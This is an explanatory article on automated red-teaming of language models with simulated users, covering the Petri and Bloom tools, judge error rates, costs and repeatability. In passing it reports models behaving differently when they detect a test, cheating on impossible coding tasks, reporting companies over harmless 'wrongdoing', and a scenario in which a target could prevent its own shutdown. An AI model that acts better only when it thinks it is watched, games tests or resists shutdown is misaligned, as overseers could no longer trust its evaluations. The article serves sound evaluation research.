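# Scaling automated red-teaming with simulated users: cost, repeatability and the reliability of the judge

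## How simulated-user testing works and where its errors enter

Automated red-teaming uses AI models instead of human testers to search for another AI model's failures. The name comes from military and computer-security exercises, in which a "red team" plays the attacker. In tests with simulated users, one model plays a user talking to the model under test, and another reads the finished conversation and scores it. Developers and outside evaluators publish the results as average scores or as the percentage of conversations in which the model misbehaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of two new Claude models that September, describes about 4,100 such sessions for each model it compared.

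The main reason to use models is that they can hold and score far more conversations than a team of people could read. But the final percentage depends on several models, only one of which is the model under test.

### From a brief to a percentage

In a hypothetical test, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will help people forge documents. A tester writes a short brief in which a student who has missed a deadline asks for help requesting an extension and, after a few messages, asks for a doctor's letter about an illness that never happened. This brief, called the *seed instruction*, specifies the situation but not the wording of the student's messages.

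A model called the *simulated user* then plays the student. It opens politely, accepts a draft email to the tutor, and then writes that it was never ill but needs something on clinic paper by tonight. In more elaborate tests, a single model called an *auditor* plans the whole session, plays the user, and makes up the output of any tools that the chatbot calls. Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for such tests, works this way.

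The chatbot under test is the *target*. In this case it declines to write the letter, but it adds that medical letters usually give the dates of illness, the doctor's name and a signature, and it provides a blank template showing where these go.

The *transcript* is the record of everything both sides wrote, and a *rollout* is one complete run of the scenario. Another model, the *judge*, then scores the transcript using a written rubric. In this example, the judge scores help with forgery from 1 to 10, and the tester has decided beforehand that 6 or more counts as a failure. The judge gives a 7 because of the template, though many human readers would have passed the transcript.

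The tester collects 200 rollouts from this seed and others like it. Fourteen score 6 or more, so the tester reports an *elicitation rate* of 7%. One of the fourteen is the blank template, but readers can't tell that from the rate alone.

### The first large test

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind. Until then, testers had mostly written their questions by hand, which limited how many failures they could find. The team tested a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million different questions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on labelled examples to recognise offensive dialogue, then scored the chatbot's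 replies and flagged 18,444 of them (3.7%). Since then, testers have also used long conversations that include simulated tools, and general-purpose models following a written rubric now do much of the scoring that purpose-trained classifiers used to do.

Perez and colleagues recognised that a flawed classifier might raise many false alarms, though they worried more about the failures it missed. If false alarms were common, they advised using the classifier only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check. That advice is sound for finding failures, since dismissing a false alarm takes little more than the time to read a transcript. It is less useful for measuring how often the target fails, because every false alarm is counted as a failure.

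### Random and systematic error

Two kinds of error separate a reported rate from the true one. *Random error* arises because the sampled conversations vary by chance. If one batch of 200 rollouts contains 14 flagged conversations, a second might contain 11 or 18. The usual measure is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of conversations. For 14 flags in 200 rollouts it is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 3.5% to 10.5%. With 100 times as many rollouts (20,000) and the same rate, the interval would be ten times narrower, from about 6.6% to 7.4%.

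That calculation assumes the conversations are independent and drawn from the whole range of situations the tester cares about. A thousand rollouts from one seed give a precise estimate of the target's behaviour on that seed but little information about its behaviour on others.

*Systematic error* pushes every result the same way. The judge in the invented case treats a blank template as forgery every time, so more rollouts make the measured rate more precise without correcting the error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval for the true rate that accounts for both the judge's mistakes and sampling error. As the number of test conversations grows without limit, the uncertainty from the test set vanishes. The remaining width depends entirely on how precisely the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, which more test conversations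 do not improve.

### One million conversations

Four quantities describe how a judge's mistakes affect the count of failures. The *base rate* is the share of tested conversations in which the failure occurs. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are real failures.

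Suppose a developer runs one million conversations, and the target truly fails in one of every thousand. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Real failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flags it | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Judge does not flag it | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table (900 out of 1,000 and 989,010 out of 999,000). Precision is calculated from the top row, and it is only 900 out of 10,890, or 8%. The judge wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every real failure, so most of the conversations it flags are harmless.

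The share of conversations that the judge flags follows from the first three quantities:

observed rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

With these numbers, the expected reported rate is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01089. The developer reports a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. The 95% interval is very narrow, from about 1.07% to 1.11%, and the true rate lies far outside it. A reader who judges reliability by the width of the interval will trust this result more than one from a test of 10,000 conversations, although both tests have the same bias.

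The reported figure also barely changes with the true failure rate. If the developer halves the true rate, the reported figure falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%, and a target that never fails would still score 1.00%. Switching to a judge with a specificity of 99.5% would lower the figure to 0.59% with no change in the target, and a careless reader could mistake that for a safety improvement.

According to Lee and colleagues, this judge's false alarms and missed failures cancel out when the base rate of failure is about 9%. Below that rate the judge reports too many failures, and above it too few. Simulated tests fall on both sides of that rate, since some look for rare accidents and others use attacks that succeed most of the time.

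For rare failures, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. They note that when one item in a thousand breaks a rule, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. That rate is equivalent to 99.9% specificity and is a tenth of the false alarm rate of the judge in the table. The team therefore tunes its prompts primarily to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. Their experts also found that the false alarms were mostly borderline cases, like the blank template, and rarely innocent material. Some of the excess in an inflated rate may therefore be behaviour that a developer would want to know about,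 even though it is not the behaviour named in the headline.

Overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to any of this. The judge in the example is right about 99.0% of the conversations, but a useless judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on model judges, much of which measures whether a judge ranks answers as people do but not what it misses.

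Judge error affects comparisons between models less. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on two targets, the false alarms largely cancel, and the gap between the two reported rates is 0.89 times the true gap (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one). However, the judge's error rates can differ between targets. It will raise more false alarms on a target that refuses and then offers a blank template than on one that refuses in a single line, which leaves little to misread. An evaluator who has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled transcripts can also solve the formula for the base rate.

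### Where the errors enter

The formula covers only the judge, but errors enter at five points: the choice of scenarios, the simulated user, the target's awareness of the test, the judge, and the summary of the scores.

**Choice of scenarios.** The base rate in the formula is the rate among the tested conversations, which the tester chooses. Perez and colleagues showed how much this choice can change the rate. Their first half million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After they trained the questioning model to provoke such replies, the rate rose above 40% with the same chatbot and classifier. About 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible was an effective way to provoke offensive replies. Neither rate estimates how often ordinary users would see such replies. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios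 in its own audit do not come from the distribution of real use either. Most of the audit's sessions are in English, and its coverage of very long sessions is limited.

The simulated student said it had never been ill. A real student would probably not have mentioned that, and the target might then have replied differently. Such differences can build up over many turns, since each message responds to the one before. In the multi-turn tests that Perez and colleagues ran, one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely, so a second message that is slightly too provocative can affect the rest of the transcript.

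*Evaluation awareness* is a target's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. There is better evidence on the recognition than on the change in behaviour. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

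Awareness of being tested can bias a result in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a target may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulated action harms nobody. How much this happens seems to depend on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that suggests otherwise for one recent model. The experiment used a task that tempted models to cheat. When the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the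 work tentative, and a blunt announcement is a stronger cue than most tests give. Still, a drop of that size would be larger than most differences between models that such tests report.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's readings of model internals suggest that awareness of a test shaped some concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour, so a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the audit scores up or down.

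**The judge.** A panel of judges would do better than one if their mistakes were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 wrong verdicts by one judge on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. Three other model judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. When judges misread the same transcripts, a majority vote keeps much of the error. Using one model in two roles raises a similar worry. In the September audit, Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 as both the investigator (its word for an auditor) and the judge, so any blind spot in that model could affect both the conversation and its score.

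The summary of scores depends on the threshold and the mix of conversations. Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 would have removed the blank template from the count. The mix matters as much. Adding 200 rollouts about holiday plans would have lowered the rate from 7% to 3.5%, with no change in the target. Anthropic scores nearly every transcript on several dozen dimensions, many of them unrelated to the scenario, so it warns that some absolute scores are hard to interpret and uses the scores mainly to compare models.

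Each stage takes the previous stage's output as given, so an early error can pass through later stages that work perfectly. Suppose the simulated student is so blunt that the target treats the conversation as a test and refuses where it would have helped a real student. The judge correctly scores the refusal as harmless, and the reported rate comes out too low for real students. People who relabel the transcript will agree with the judge, because the transcript does contain a refusal. Relabeling can reveal the judge's mistakes, but someone has to compare the simulated user with real users to find the simulated user's mistakes.

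## Petri: what an automated audit costs

Petri runs all of these stages as one program. A tester supplies seed instructions and picks an auditor, a target and a judge, and Petri returns scored transcripts. Its documentation has enough detail for a reader to work out what one simulated conversation costs and which spending improves the result.

### How an audit runs

A seed instruction can be as short as "See if the target can infer its cutoff date", an example from *Running Audits* in Meridian Labs' Petri documentation. The auditor builds everything else. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives to a deployed model), invents tools, such as an email account or a file store, and their output, and sends the first message as the user.

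If the target refuses, or remarks that the situation looks like a test, the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier message and try something else, or start again from the beginning. The target keeps no record of the abandoned attempt. Each attempt is called a *branch*, and one audit may contain several branches that share an opening. The auditor has 30 turns by default.

The judge then reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy, "concerning" behaviour and evaluation awareness. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 and cites particular messages to justify the score. A few dimensions measure the quality of the audit instead of the target's behaviour, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the two models got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*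 advises checking those scores first, because testers can't learn anything about the target from a broken audit.

In a case from Petri's launch, Anthropic had the auditor set up targets as autonomous assistants in fictional companies, give them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and hide evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some targets tried to report the company, and a few did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The team then removed one element at a time (the target's freedom to act, the involvement of the company's leaders) to see which ones drove the behaviour. Each variant required changing a paragraph in Petri, rather than writing a new set of emails and documents by hand.

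### From Anthropic to Meridian Labs

The first version of Petri, released in October 2025, included 111 seed scenarios and a pilot comparison of 14 models. Anthropic described the results as "very provisional" because the scenarios miss many edge cases and the auditors are AI systems with their own limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic built the test, chose the scenarios and made the top-ranked model, which is a conflict of interest even if the work is careful.

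Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 new seeds and measures to make the conversations more realistic. Version 3.0 split the auditor and the target into components that testers can change separately, and connected Petri to Bloom, a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. With that release, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. Anthropic announced the handover on 7 May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Donates Petri, Releases Major Update*.

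Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used Petri as the basis for its tests for sabotage of AI research, and its red team now helps develop the tool.

### The price of one conversation

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Before it can write its tenth message, someone has to send it the first nine again, and the provider charges for every token it reads. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) If each turn adds t tokens, then over n turns each model reads

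t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

so the reading grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. With 30 turns of 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 465,000 tokens and so does the target, although the finished conversation is only 30,000 tokens long. (This counts each turn in full, including the reply being written, so it is slightly high.) The judge reads the 30,000 tokens once. That makes 960,000 tokens of input. Cutting the limit to 15 turns would reduce the reading for each of the first two models to 120,000 tokens, about a quarter, and Meridian Labs accordingly names the turn limit as one of the two main controls on cost. The other is compaction, which shortens the auditor's record of a long audit at some loss of detail.

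Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. The auditor and target together write 30,000 tokens, and the estimate below includes another 2,000 for the judge's scores and explanations.

Prompt caching greatly reduces the cost, because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges much less to reread it. In this example, the auditor and the target each store 30,000 new tokens over the conversation and read the other 435,000 from the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens, $1.25 per million tokens stored and $0.10 per million reread. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the prices of an expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2, as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for rereading, also per million tokens. Storing a million tokens should cost $10 if the company's usual 25%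 surcharge applies.

| Model in all three roles | One audit | 1,000 audits | 1,000,000 audits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5, no caching | $1.12 | $1,120 | $1.12 million |
| Haiku 4.5, with caching | $0.35 | $352 | $352,000 |
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $8.96 | $8,960 | $8.96 million |
| Fable 5.2, with caching | $2.29 | $2,294 | $2.29 million |

Without caching, input makes up 86% of the Fable bill, and nearly all of that is rereading. With caching, the rereading costs 17 cents, and more than half of the bill is for text that the models write. At this length, the cost with caching grows almost in proportion to the number of turns, because the squared term in the formula adds little.

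Real audits will often cost more than the table suggests. The cheapest kind of cache lasts five minutes, so a slow reply can mean paying full price again. Tool definitions add text to every call. Reasoning is probably the largest cost the table omits. If the auditor uses 1,000 reasoning tokens before each of its 30 moves, that adds $1.20 at Fable's output price, raising the cached total by half. Meridian Labs warns that a full default run, with over 170 seeds, takes a few hours and a "non-trivial API spend". By the table's figures, 170 audits would cost between $60 and about $1,500.

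These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, which could afford even a million audits. But with the judge in the earlier example, running a million conversations for $2.29 million instead of ten thousand for $22,940 would only have narrowed the interval around the same wrong rate.

### Why the auditor and judge deserve the money

Meridian Labs advises testers to choose the target by their research question regardless of price, to use a strong reasoning model as the auditor, and to use the strongest model they have as the judge. The auditor usually uses the most tokens, because it processes the whole history and reasons about its next move at every turn. But in the organisation's experience, a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits, and scoring cannot make up for a scenario that failed to develop.

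Upgrading the judge costs less than upgrading the auditor because the judge reads each transcript only once. Starting from Haiku in every role, with caching, switching only the judge to Fable adds 28 cents to an audit, while switching only the auditor adds 83 cents before counting any extra reasoning. The judge has to score dozens of dimensions in a single pass, and Meridian Labs warns that the noise from a weaker judge can hide real differences between targets. Testers can also save the transcripts and have a second judge score them later without paying for the conversations again.

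None of this removes systematic error, since a judge's price says nothing about its specificity on the behaviour in question.

### What 1,086 scores mean

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a design that spends extra on both the auditor and the judge. Each target went through all 181 seeds twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. At the cached Fable prices above, the conversations in such a design would cost $715 per target and the judging $348, or about $1,060 in total.

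Using models from several companies makes the averages depend less on the quirks of any one of them, but the 1,086 scores are still not independent. Each seed produces two conversations and each conversation receives three scores, so the scores are correlated. In the extreme case where the seed alone determined the score, the target would have only 181 independent results, and the interval would be √6, or about 2.4, times as wide as one calculated from 1,086 independent scores. A tester with money left over would usually learn more from new seeds than from a fourth judge.

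Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing targets, as it does in its later system card. The absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". A target that scores 0.5 for deception on 20 seeds and zero on all others would average 0.090 over the original 111 seeds, but adding 70 unrelated seeds would lower the average to 0.055. If two targets are run on the same 181 seeds, the difference between their scores is still somewhat meaningful because the mixture of seeds is the same.

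Meridian Labs gives a second reason to look at differences. Judges are fairly consistent within one rubric but not well calibrated across dimensions, so a 4 for sycophancy and a 4 for deception need not be equally bad. If a tester rewords the rubric halfway through, the comparison is void and the tester has to score every target again. The comparison is also void if the auditor failed more often with one target than with the other.

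### Human testers

*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) directly compares the cost of automated and human testing. It describes a tool, developed at Grammarly, that reads a conversational agent's code, searches the literature for likely weaknesses, and then plays users who probe each one. The tool and ten professional annotators tested the same two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles, using the same rubrics. The annotators' round took ten days and cost an estimated $1,600, at $20 an hour. The tool finished a run in 20 to 30 minutes for about $3.

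The $1,600 for annotators covered tests of both agents, while the $3 for the tool covered only one, so the fair comparison is $800 against $3. For each agent, the annotators held three conversations apiece, or 30 in total, while the tool ran 18. Each conversation therefore cost about $27 with annotators and 17 cents with the tool. Each annotator worked only eight hours, so the ten days also include scheduling.

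The $3 figure is also doubtful. Multiplying the paper's token counts by its listed prices per thousand tokens gives at least $68. If "thousand" should be "million", the result is under 20 cents. All of these figures are far below $800, so the direction of the finding holds, but the ratio is too uncertain to quote to two digits.

The annotators and the tool also covered different problems. Five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone and three about the article writer's, while the tool reported no such problem with either agent. Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that people notice interpersonal faults that are hard to list in advance as weaknesses. The tool tested the planner on five kinds of difficulty that no annotator had raised, including contradictory demands and nonsensical input. The planner scored above 8 out of 10 on four of the five, so wider coverage did not always reveal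 more failures.

Dreadnode, a security firm with a stake in the result, published a paper on its own red-teaming agent, which a single operator used to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The agent reported success in 85% of them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds several qualifications. The run covered only part of the firm's catalogue, and a comprehensive assessment takes closer to days. The target was a mid-sized open model from April 2025. One model, Kimi 2.5, served as both attacker and judge. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human testers, and one co-author says that skilled people are still better at long-horizon reasoning and at social engineering that depends on context. The run is good evidence about throughput, but it doesn't show how many of the 674 attacks an expert would have tried, or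 would have scored the same way.

When conversations are this cheap, reading them costs more than producing them. A transcript of 30,000 tokens is about 22,500 words, which takes an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. At $20 an hour, that is $30 of someone's time for a conversation that cost $2.29 to produce. In practice people skim, helped by the judge's references to particular messages.

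### What realism adds to the bill

The target model may detect that a cheap simulated conversation isn't real, for example because the auditor has invented a company with an oddly convenient tool or a user whose messages don't read like a real person's. Better simulation can remove the cues that come from the environment, but not those that come from the task itself. Unusual authority and access to secret documents are signs of a test however well the auditor writes the emails, and the test can't be run without them.

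Version 2.0 tried to reduce the environmental cues in two ways. A *realism classifier*, another prompted model, checks the auditor's moves at each turn and triggers a rewrite when one looks implausible. The team also rewrote seeds by hand, adding specific names and background so that the auditor had less to invent, and deleting phrases that mentioned a lack of oversight. On Claude targets, Anthropic found a median relative drop in evaluation awareness of 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone, and 47.3% with both. The combined drop would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%. The measure covers only awareness that targets expressed in words, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence on how much unspoken awareness fell.

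The classifier uses the auditor's model unless the tester picks a cheaper one. If it rereads the whole conversation before each message, it adds about $0.39 to a cached Fable audit, or $3.72 without caching, plus the cost of every rewrite. The seeds also require staff time, but only once.

As a side effect, scores for unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for, fell for several targets, especially with both measures in place. After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that this was probably because the more realistic scenarios put the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with mundane material, and some targets missed or ignored it. Someone comparing the old and new versions could easily mistake the lower scores for better behaviour, or for proof that realism makes models safer.

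A more thorough remedy is to give the auditor real deployment materials so that it does not have to invent the environment. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They measured realism by showing a judge model an audit transcript beside a real one and asking which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for real use, and 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Across 50 audits in which the target had to fix code to pass an impossible test, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

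These audits ran for up to 60 turns. At 1,000 tokens a turn, the formula above gives 1.83 million tokens read by each model, about four times the 30-turn figure. Somebody also had to collect the library. The extra realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the task, so the cruder audits would have given much the same answer for this model and behaviour. Kissane and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain of being watched.

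Real resources raised the win rate less in a high-stakes scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. With resources alone, the rate stayed near zero because the task itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding resources to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%.

*Dish*, an add-on to Petri, places the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, with that program's own system prompt and tools. These system prompts can be long, and the target processes them again at every turn. A 20,000-token prompt would add 600,000 input tokens over 30 turns, more than the conversation itself.

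Testers can also make audits more realistic by using more computation. In *critique refinement*, a method from 2026, the auditor drafts a move, the target model criticises its realism, the auditor revises it, and the target model picks the more convincing draft. With two rounds of criticism in each of four parallel attempts, the realism win rate tripled for three of four targets and stated evaluation awareness fell by about half. But the win rate stayed below 50%, and steady gains in realism required multiplying the computation each time.

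The researchers also used a similar amount of computation on ordinary audits of up to 235 turns, which gave the auditor room for eight or nine branches. The worst branch of these longer audits showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits, but even their most realistic branch was less convincing. So for current models, a tester who wants examples of failure does better to use the extra computation on more attempts. There is a reason to use it on realism if the tester wants to know how a target behaves when it does not suspect a test, though even the refined audits did not pass for real use.

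### Which branch counts

A headline rate of evaluation awareness can hide how audits with more than one attempt were counted. If the target mentions a test, but doesn't mention one after the auditor rolls back and tries again, it is unclear whether the audit should count as showing evaluation awareness.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish three measures of an outcome: whether it appears on the last branch, whether it appears on any branch, and the share of branches on which it appears, averaged over audits. The third measure covers all branches but does not require the outcome to appear on every one.

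The choice matters because the auditor decides when to roll back based on what the target has just done. In an invented example, a target mentions a test in 20% of attempts, and the auditor starts over whenever this happens, up to three attempts in all. The last branch contains such a mention only if all three attempts do, which happens in 0.8% of audits. In a second example, a target misbehaves in 20% of attempts, and the auditor keeps trying until it does, again up to three times.

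| What happens in 20% of attempts | Last branch | Average over branches | Any branch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target mentions a test; auditor retries when it does | 0.8% | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Target misbehaves; auditor retries until it does | 48.8% | 32.3% | 48.8% |

Counting only the last branches would make the first target look almost unaware and the second look more than twice as badly behaved as it is on a single try. Souly and colleagues saw the first effect in their data, where awareness was generally lower on the last branch because the auditor had often rolled back after stronger signs of awareness.

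All of these rules are reasonable, and the institute's study uses each for a different purpose. To compare its own version of Petri with the original, it reports the result from the last branch, which measures how well an auditor can find a path that raises no suspicion. To measure how often models mention testing, it averages over branches. For sabotage, it counts an audit if the judge flagged any branch, which makes sense when a single act of sabotage would matter. Petri's standard judge, which reads every branch before giving one score, is probably closest to this last rule. Kissane and colleagues scored only the final branch. Rates from these studies can't be compared without first converting them, which requires the branch-by-branch results.

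Flagging an audit when any of its branches is flagged also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless branches and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 7.7% of harmless audits with eight branches. In the institute's study, the judge flagged a small share of audits for sabotage. People reviewed a subset of those flags, and every flag they reviewed was a false positive. In most of them, the target had given a reasonable justification for a suboptimal choice.

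## Bloom: whether a repeated test gives the same answer

Petri's auditor can roll a conversation back and try something else, which suits a search for failures but makes Petri awkward for measuring how often a known failure occurs. Anthropic released a second tool, Bloom, for that job in December 2025. Bloom writes many scenarios around one chosen behaviour and runs each conversation straight through (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also repeated parts of their tests, which gives some idea of what stays stable from one run to the next.

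### Four stages and a configuration file

A tester first writes a configuration file called a seed, which contains more than a Petri seed instruction. It describes the behaviour, includes any example transcripts, and sets the model for each role, the length of the conversations, and how much the scenarios should differ.

Bloom then works in four stages. In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour for the later stages to use. In *ideation*, Bloom generates the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target. In *rollout*, an auditor plays the user and any tools until it brings out the behaviour or runs out of turns. In *judgment*, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole set, which the developers call a suite. In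 their results, a score of 7 or more counts towards the elicitation rate.

Running the same configuration file again produces new scenarios, so Gupta and colleagues ask people to cite every Bloom result together with its configuration file. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for a newer version built on Petri, describes one option to keep and reuse the generated scenarios and another to run each scenario several times. When two testers both say they ran the test again, one may therefore have reused the same scenarios while the other generated new ones.

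### Three ways to repeat a test

The strictest way to repeat a test is to send the target exactly the same words, which Bloom supports for single-turn tests. Only the target's reply and the judge's score can then change, so this is the best design for a regression check, which tests whether a new version of a chatbot fails on prompts that the old one handled. But a developer who keeps tuning against the same 200 prompts may improve the chatbot's responses to those prompts and little else.

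A looser repeat keeps the scenario but lets the simulated user respond afresh. In the forged-letter example, the student still wants a doctor's letter but reacts to whatever the chatbot says. This works well for comparing models, because a scripted second message may not fit a model's answer to the first. It also shows whether a failure happens every time or only when the conversation goes a particular way. But two models no longer face quite the same test, since one that refuses early may meet a pushier student than one that hedges.

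Regenerating the suite replaces the scenarios as well. A developer who has trained the chatbot to stop handing out blank medical templates should regenerate the suite before calling the problem fixed. The old scenarios can only show that the chatbot now handles doctors' letters, while a new suite might include requests for a payslip or a landlord's reference.

All three designs keep the same auditor, judge and description of the behaviour, so none of them can reveal a systematic error in these.

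### How much Bloom's results moved

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours. For each model and behaviour they generated three suites of 100 rollouts, 19,200 conversations in all, with Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except the target. The elicitation rate mostly varied little between suites, and often far less than it varied between models. For one of the behaviours, delusional sycophancy (encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs), Anthropic lists a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

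Three suites are enough to reveal a very unstable test, but too few to measure stability precisely. If suite results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation calculated from three of them runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

The team also tested whether Bloom could distinguish models known to differ. They took ten "quirks" from earlier research and created an altered Claude for each by adding an instruction to its system prompt, which they hid from the auditor and the judge. They ran 50 rollouts on each altered model and 50 on its normal counterpart, and did this three times. Bloom separated the two in nine of the ten cases. For example, the model instructed to defend the dignity of inanimate objects did so in roughly 70% of rollouts, while the normal model almost never did. The exception was self-promotion. The team read those transcripts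 and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but most regressions are smaller. With 150 rollouts on each side and rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference in rates is about 11 percentage points either way, even if every rollout is independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, a developer would need about 1,900 conversations with each version.

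The results were less reassuring for individual scenarios. The team ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that those with very high or very low average scores changed little, while those in the middle varied a lot. Some of this is arithmetic, because five whole-number scores that average 9.8 must be four 10s and a 9. But five scores that average 5.4 could all be 5s and 6s, and many of the middle scenarios instead scored high in some runs and low in others after small differences in the conversation. The same pattern appeared when the team made five slightly different versions of each of ten scenarios.

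Unstable scenarios can mislead a developer who is confirming a fix. If a scenario produces a failure half the time, a single replay will pass half the time even if the developer has changed nothing. Without a fix, five passes in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

To isolate the judge, Gupta and colleagues had models score the same three suites of 50 transcripts five times, changing a small part of the prompt each time so that the provider could not reuse cached text. The Claude models almost never changed their scores, and Claude Sonnet 4 was especially steady. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly on transcripts with high average scores and when it scored without extended reasoning.

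This alone does not show that Claude is the better judge. The judge in the forged-letter example has zero variance across repeats because it wrongly scores a blank template as forgery every time. Averaging repeated scores helps with a judge like GPT-5, whose random variation partly cancels, but it does not correct an error that recurs on every reading. Finding such an error requires a label from outside the system.

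The team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges using the Spearman correlation. This measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the transcripts, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.23.

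Forty transcripts leave a wide margin around the best figure. The usual method converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and its standard error 0.164. Going 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back gives an interval from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Even that is slightly generous, because the best of 11 judges is likely to have had some luck. Gupta and colleagues also point out that they had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two. And the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so there were only three or four for each, too few to show how well the judge handles any one of them.

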